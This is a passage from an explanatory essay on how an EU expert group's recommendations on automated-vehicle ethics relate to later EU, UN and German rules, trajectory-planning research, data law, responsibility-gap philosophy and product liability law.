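European lawmakers returned to that question two years later in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation sets technical requirements that the driving systems of fully automated vehicles must meet for type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model. It covers vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes and automated valet parking. When there is an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the system may not weight people by personal characteristics or put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those outside. Its strategy for avoiding or softening collisions should also take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

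The ban on using personal characteristics probably came from Germany. In 2017 the German ethics commission rejected distinctions by age, sex and physical or mental constitution, and the expert group credited that commission and other earlier groups with such a ban. In 2021 the German parliament added a similar ban to section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which also refers to an unavoidable alternative danger to human life. The close match in wording suggests that the rule passed from the German commission to the German statute and then to the EU. However, the European Commission names neither the expert group nor the German commission in the regulation's recitals, articles or collision requirements.

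The rule about people outside the vehicle also resembles the German guidelines, which forbid those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing uninvolved people. The rule forbids a system from putting the passenger before the pedestrian, but a system that counts both lives equally would comply. It doesn't settle which of them to save when only one can survive.

The provision on vulnerability is closest to Recommendation 5, where the expert group said it was going beyond the German guidelines. But the provision could also have come from the parent regulation, which the EU adopted in November 2019 and whose title already included the protection of vulnerable road users. The report may have contributed, but the text gives no evidence that it did.

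The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall level of risk for occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. On a natural reading, setting B would pass, since its total is well below the baseline. The definition omits the expert group's separate protection for each category. When manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, they must consider data from "competently and carefully driven" vehicles where available. This is closer to ETSC's position than to the report's open benchmark. The Commission also requires compliance with local traffic rules, without the exceptions that the expert group wanted lawmakers to explore.

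The amendment of March 2026 left all these requirements unchanged. The EU had limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking. While parking themselves, these vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. At such speeds, braking should prevent most dilemmas. The recitals cite technical progress and alignment with UN rules as the reasons for the change, and do not mention the report.

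### UN rules

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved its first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals, while a global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 was still not in force in early December. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the contracting parties do so.

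According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters relied less on pass-or-fail tests than on audited safety management, a structured safety argument from the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. Recommendation 1 had called for continuous monitoring. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, as ETSC preferred, but manufacturers may still disagree about how well such a driver performs. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let them explain how they apply the benchmark and would not presume any one approach to be better.

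*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the January draft, under which the system "shall aim to mitigate" the severity of unavoidable collisions. Taken alone, this instruction does not specify how to weigh different people's injuries. It could even favour hitting a motorcyclist with a helmet over one without, one of the oldest examples in the debate.

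Neither UN News nor Sidley credits the expert group. The German commission is not an obvious source either, because the quoted wording does not ban the use of personal characteristics. Canada's delegate traced the rules to UN work that began a decade earlier, well before either group reported.

### Research on trajectory planning

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, engineers in Munich, openly used the report in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). They presented software that they described as the first of its kind in line with the group's 20 recommendations. Their trajectory planner compares many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path, it estimates how likely a collision with each road user is and how much harm it would cause. It then combines five principles: reduce the total risk, give priority to the person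 at greatest risk, treat people equally, take account of responsibility, and keep risks below an acceptable maximum. They tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

The report influenced the planner directly, but the expert group had offered no figures for how much weight each principle should get, so the researchers had to decide this themselves. The planner falls short of Recommendation 5, which concerns the harm that whole groups suffer over time, because it only divides risk within a single traffic scene. A car could divide the risk fairly in every scene and still leave cyclists worse off over a year, for example if it often drove on narrow streets full of them. The German commission may also have had some influence, since one of its members, the philosopher Christoph Lütge, had written with the same three researchers about the ethics of risk in 2021.

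### Privacy, fairness and explanations

In Recommendations 7 to 15, Bonnefon and colleagues start from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Companies should ask for consent before using data for purposes the vehicle doesn't need, such as advertising, and may not refuse service to someone who declines. Because a person who needs a ride home late at night is in no position to negotiate, the group also wants industry standards that protect people without relying on consent. It asks for safeguards against inferring sensitive information from anonymous data, and for ways to warn pedestrians that vehicles are recording them. It wants independent bodies to check algorithms for bias, such as a ride service avoiding certain neighbourhoods or a detection system recognising people with darker skin less reliably. Weather, map and crash data should be open to all where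 privacy law allows. People should also be able to get explanations they can understand, such as what would have had to be different for the car not to swerve, and public bodies should teach them enough about data and algorithms to use those explanations.

Later EU data law overlaps with several of these recommendations but does not cite the report. Under the Data Act of 2023, which has applied since September 2025, users of connected products can obtain the data their products generate and have it sent to another company. This gives drivers more control, as the expert group wanted, but the act covers connected products of all kinds, from cars to household appliances. The German commission had also said in 2017 that owners and users should decide whether to pass on their vehicle's data, so the report is not the earliest ethics document on driving that could have influenced the act.

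The group based its recommendation on open data (Recommendation 13) on the EU's Open Data Directive of 2019, which had already provided for free access to certain "high-value" public datasets. The Commission's 2023 list of those datasets includes maps and weather data. Its mobility category covers transport networks and inland waterways, but not the crash and near-crash data that the group had asked for.

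The AI Act of 2024 largely exempts vehicles that need type approval, but requires the Commission to take the act's main safeguards into account when it writes future vehicle rules. In the recitals, lawmakers acknowledged the expert group that wrote the Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. Bonnefon and colleagues also drew on those guidelines, which may explain some of the similarities between their report and the act. Explaining how automated vehicles behave remains a practical problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked UN regulators in October 2026 to consider whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need separate rules, partly because investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

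People outside the vehicle have gained least from the new data laws. The Data Act gives rights to those who own, rent or lease a product, so a pedestrian filmed by a passing car still has to rely on the GDPR. The expert group had warned that the GDPR does not cover anonymised data, even when a company can use the data to infer something private about someone.

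## Responsibility for automated vehicles in the research, the report and later law

Even an automated vehicle that meets every safety standard will sometimes hurt somebody, and people will want to know who is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel argued that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator is held responsible for a machine's behaviour. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and Matthias thought that people cannot be responsible for behaviour they cannot foresee. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, a situation that calls for someone to take responsibility even though it would be unfair to assign it to anyone.

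The philosopher Robert Sparrow had a similar worry about autonomous weapons. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann apply both men's view to driving. If a self-driving car hits someone, the victim may have nobody to hold responsible.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, thought Matthias had found only part of the problem. In their example, a driver uses an automated driving system. One company builds the car, another its digital systems and a third the machine learning, which may draw on data from many other drivers. Separate agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. If the car causes an avoidable crash, each of them may have a good excuse, because nobody could have predicted how all the contributions would combine. This "problem of many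 hands" also occurs in large bureaucracies that use no learning machines, but AI makes this problem worse because the outcome is harder to predict and explain.

They call the result a culpability gap, in which nobody can legitimately be blamed for a wrong. People who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful. Victims may find it harder to get compensation, and an angry public may look for a scapegoat.

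A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain to one another what they did and why. An engineer might be unable to tell a victim's family why the car failed to brake, because the software is opaque or another company keeps its part secret. People then become less aware of their own role and lose a useful incentive to think about how their work affects others.

Public bodies face a public accountability gap when they rely on software, because much of their discretion passes from officials to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. A road authority, for example, might approve a vehicle without being able to explain to citizens why it was safe enough. Citizens then have less control over the authority, and the authority learns less from its mistakes.

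The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises before anything goes wrong. The people who design, regulate or use a system may fail to prevent avoidable harm because they do not know that they have a duty to prevent it, or because they lack the skill or motivation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their side effects are not her concern.

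Closing one gap may not close another. Investigators might establish that a rare combination of sensor readings had caused the car's error. The family would then have an explanation, but there would still be nobody to blame if nobody could have known about the fault beforehand.

### Meaningful human control

The Delft group's remedy came from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The system here includes the vehicle, the road, the traffic rules and the people involved. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand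 what it can and cannot do, and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the conditions to dual-mode vehicles, which switch between human and automated driving. They ranked a driver's reasons by how directly each bears on what the vehicle does. The intention to brake is the most direct, followed by the plan to get home safely and then the laws and norms of society.

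In the 2016 Tesla crash, the car tracked the driver's immediate intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked, but it did not track his plan to arrive safely. It failed to detect the lorry, and it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings to take the wheel. A car that could do both would be more automated and also under more meaningful control.

Tracing fails if one party has the knowledge and another has the responsibility. A manufacturer may know the limits of its system but use terms and conditions to shift responsibility to the driver, who accepts it while overestimating the car's abilities or their own.

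Tracking is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio considered a simple rule under which a car follows an immediate intention unless it conflicts with a more distant reason. They imagined Lucy, who is driving herself home in fog when her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, which serves her plan to get home. John reaches the same wreck with the automation on and tries to drive past. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because he has a legal duty to rescue. The philosophers do not insist on this policy and say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

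Herman Veluwenkamp, in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), objected that the system must track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count in favour of an action. A drunk driver's wish to speed explains his behaviour but is not a good reason for the car to speed. Veluwenkamp also argued that tracking can help assign responsibility only if the framework assumes that different people can have different reasons. Many consequentialists deny this, because they think everyone has the same reason to bring about the best outcome. The Delft standard is therefore not fully neutral between moral theories, and Keeling had made a similar complaint about the necessity argument.

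Researchers are still working out how to turn the two conditions into an engineering method. Suryana's (2026) Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, addresses this problem.

### The report's five forms of responsibility

In their chapter on responsibility, Bonnefon and colleagues reject the idea that automation reduces human responsibility. They think it redistributes responsibility, with more falling on manufacturers and policymakers and different tasks falling on users. They distinguish five forms, which largely match the four gaps:

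| Form in the report | Recommendation | Corresponding gap |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation: knowing one's duties | 16 | Active responsibility |
| Virtue: being able and willing to fulfil them | 17 | Active responsibility |
| Accountability: explaining what happened and one's part in it | 18 | Moral and public accountability |
| Culpability: being open to blame | 19 | Culpability |
| Liability: facing legal consequences, mainly paying compensation | 20 | Partly culpability |

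The expert group's citations show Delft's influence on its treatment of responsibility. For its list, the group cites the then unpublished paper on the four gaps and work by Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand. It cites two other Delft papers, on human control, for Recommendations 18 and 19. Santoni de Sio in turn thanked the expert group, particularly John Danaher and Karolina Zawieska, for helping to develop the four-gaps paper.

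In Recommendation 16, the expert group asks policymakers to set up forums where engineers, companies, researchers and the public can agree on who must do what. The forums are needed partly because car engineers and software engineers may have learned different ideas of their duty to society. The group also wants ethics teaching and accreditation for developers.

People may know their duties but fail to act on them, for example because they fear losing their jobs if they raise a concern. In Recommendation 17, the expert group therefore asks companies to reward employees who take responsibility, and governments to adapt driver training and licences to the new tasks. It takes aviation's culture of safety and medicine's culture of care as models. The group concedes that legislation alone cannot create such a culture, which also makes it hard to check whether anyone has followed the recommendation.

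Recommendation 18 requires that the people concerned can understand each movement of a vehicle by reference to choices that at least one person made, but it doesn't require investigators to trace each movement to one person's act. Explaining a failure is not an admission of guilt, and engineers may speak more openly if an explanation doesn't automatically expose them to punishment.

The tracing condition reappears in Recommendation 19. The expert group wants every organisation, network and technology involved to have at least one person, and ideally more, who has enough power, knowledge and expertise and knows that others may rightly blame them if something goes wrong. It adds that nobody should deploy technology that the people available are not able to manage.

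If this demand were loosely worded, a company could meet it by appointing a safety officer to take the blame. Including the word "power" should prevent this, because an officer who cannot delay a launch does not qualify.

In Recommendation 20, the expert group calls for clear rules on compensation, possibly including new insurance systems and payment without proof of fault. It also warns that companies must not use insurance as a substitute for preventing crashes, explaining them or accepting deserved blame.

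### Handing control back to the driver

Drivers are the most likely scapegoats, because they are often the last people who could have prevented a crash. Under Recommendation 2, manufacturers should assume that users will misuse automation, deliberately or not, and design for it. When a car reaches the limits of its system, it should give clear and timely guidance and never hand over control suddenly. Users share responsibility for obviously incorrect behaviour only if they had the ability and a fair opportunity to behave safely.

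As evidence, Bonnefon and colleagues cite a simulator study in which, by their account, no participant kept the car on the road when given two seconds to react to a failure just before a curve. In that study, reported in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) had ten people drive a winding two-way road with a side stick, at a speed limit of 50 km/h. At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded. All five people in the fully automated mode, in which they could take their hands off the stick, left the road. But all five in a "highly automated" mode, which still needed slight guidance from them, stayed on the road, although some strayed briefly into the opposite lane.

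Flemisch and colleagues give no two-second figure, and they call their data preliminary. The expert group's phrase "no participant" is true of only half the sample. The full result is more useful to designers because it suggests that drivers who stay slightly involved can recover from a failure that uninvolved drivers cannot. People also turned their attention to other tasks when the system allowed it, completing an average of 6.6 visual search tasks while driving in manual mode and 35.2 in full automation.

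Other research suggests that two seconds is far too short. Schwarz, in a paper for the Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference, cites data suggesting that people may need about 15 seconds to take over after highly automated driving, and as long as 40 to drive steadily. At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 400 metres in 15 seconds. The expert group also mentions simulator studies in which professional lorry drivers coped well with timely requests to take over in non-critical situations.

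The group gives blaming a user for a crash after a split-second handover as an example of scapegoating. Another example is blaming an individual developer for a choice the employer made. In the handover case there may be no culpability gap, since whoever approved a two-second warning knew, or should have known, that drivers could not respond in time.

In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that the operator could have intervened, but object that the legal process overlooked Uber's decision to test unsafe features on public roads and the state's decision to attract technology companies by allowing such tests.

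### Are the gaps a problem?

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* (Friedman, 2024) distinguishes people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who are concerned. The last group divides into optimists, such as the Delft philosophers, and pessimists, such as Matthias.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that it is unclear when responsibility gaps would occur if one accepts a plausible limit on when they could, and that their supposed bad consequences are no great cause for concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly support his first point. They say that a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour can legitimately be blamed. If so, unpredictability alone does not create a gap.

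Writing about military robots in 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave the best argument for tolerating responsibility gaps. They argued that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Society could accept the same for robots if the robots reduced the total risk, minimised the risk to each person and failed as rarely as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that the standard of reasonable care for AI is itself in dispute and that engineers should not settle it alone. They note that courts have become less willing to let doctors define medical negligence. This is a good reason to set the standard publicly, but it doesn't show that someone must be to blame when a car that meets such a standard kills somebody.

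Danaher, a member of the expert group, went further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that when every option wrongs somebody, leaving the choice to a machine can spare people a heavy moral burden. This relief is limited in crash dilemmas, which seem to be such choices, because people still choose how the vehicle is programmed, and a victim's family can reasonably ask them to explain it.

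The pessimists are right that one kind of case leaves a culpability gap. Suppose a company releases a carefully tested car that saves many lives, but it kills someone through a fault that nobody could have found. The managers must answer for releasing it, but blaming them would be unfair because the release was justified. No design standard can rule out this gap. Yet the managers can still explain their decision, compensate the family and correct the software, so Matthias was wrong if he thought that no useful form of responsibility would survive.

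Some lawyers would concentrate on compensation. Victims need money soon, often more than they need someone to hold responsible, and a manufacturer that pays for every crash has a reason to prevent the next one even if nobody blames it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that rich companies can treat payments as a business cost, and that liability rarely applies to risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm. They underrate the incentive, since payments for every crash could be very large, but they are right that compensation does not explain why a crash happened.

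In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Nyholm, writing from Eindhoven, argued that automated cars have a limited kind of agency, which they exercise in collaboration with people who supervise them and have authority over them. It is then useful to ask which people lead the collaboration. It may be the driver if she sets the destination and must supervise the car, or the manufacturer if it monitors and updates the car. The expert group reserves the word "agent" for humans but reaches a similar practical view.

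Nyholm's approach explains why responsibility seldom disappears altogether. But a driver who is nominally in charge may be unable to take over in time after watching a motorway for two hours, so judging her fairly also requires considering her abilities, as the tracing condition does.

### Liability law since the report

The EU replaced its 1985 rules on defective products with a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Cars already on the market by then stay under the old rules. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, and its developer as a manufacturer. Victims have to prove that a defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was at fault. When technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link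 if the victim shows that it is likely.

Several provisions directly concern the gaps. The recitals cover Matthias's case, saying that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, which helps with the problem of many hands. Foreseeable use includes some misuse caused by lack of concentration, much as Recommendation 2 proposes. However, manufacturers can escape liability if a defect could not have been discovered given the state of scientific knowledge, unless a member state removes that defence.

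Of the report's five forms of responsibility, the directive mainly covers liability. It also helps a little with accountability, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence, but companies don't have to explain themselves to the wider public. Lawmakers do not mention the expert group in the recitals. A more likely source for the directive is an earlier Commission group on liability and new technologies, which reported in 2019. Bonnefon and colleagues had referred readers to that group for Recommendation 20.

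The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a person's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. This would have tied liability more closely to culpability and covered negligent users as well as manufacturers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, leaving such claims to national law.

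Germany's 2021 amendments to the Road Traffic Act go further on obligations. They allow driverless vehicles in approved areas and divide the duties among the vehicle's keeper, a technical supervisor and the manufacturer. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and arrange for the supervisor. The supervisor must be a human, can switch the vehicle off remotely, and has to assess and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue by itself. The manufacturer must assess risks, secure the vehicle against hacking and offer training to its operators. The keeper is liable without fault and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

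These rules cover obligation and liability well. The training supports virtue, and a duty to store operating data supports accountability. Germany relies on its general negligence and criminal law for culpability. The supervisor seems to be the able and aware person described in Recommendation 19, but controls only how one vehicle operates, so a company would need someone else to answer for the vehicle's design.

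The German parliament acted less than a year after the expert group reported, but the German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines already included the idea of shifting responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and operators. Also in 2017, Germany began requiring automated cars to give drivers enough time to take over. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive already covered part of Recommendation 17 by protecting employees who report breaches of product or transport safety law. It may not protect an engineer who reports that a lawful design is too dangerous, so she may still have to rely on her employer's goodwill.
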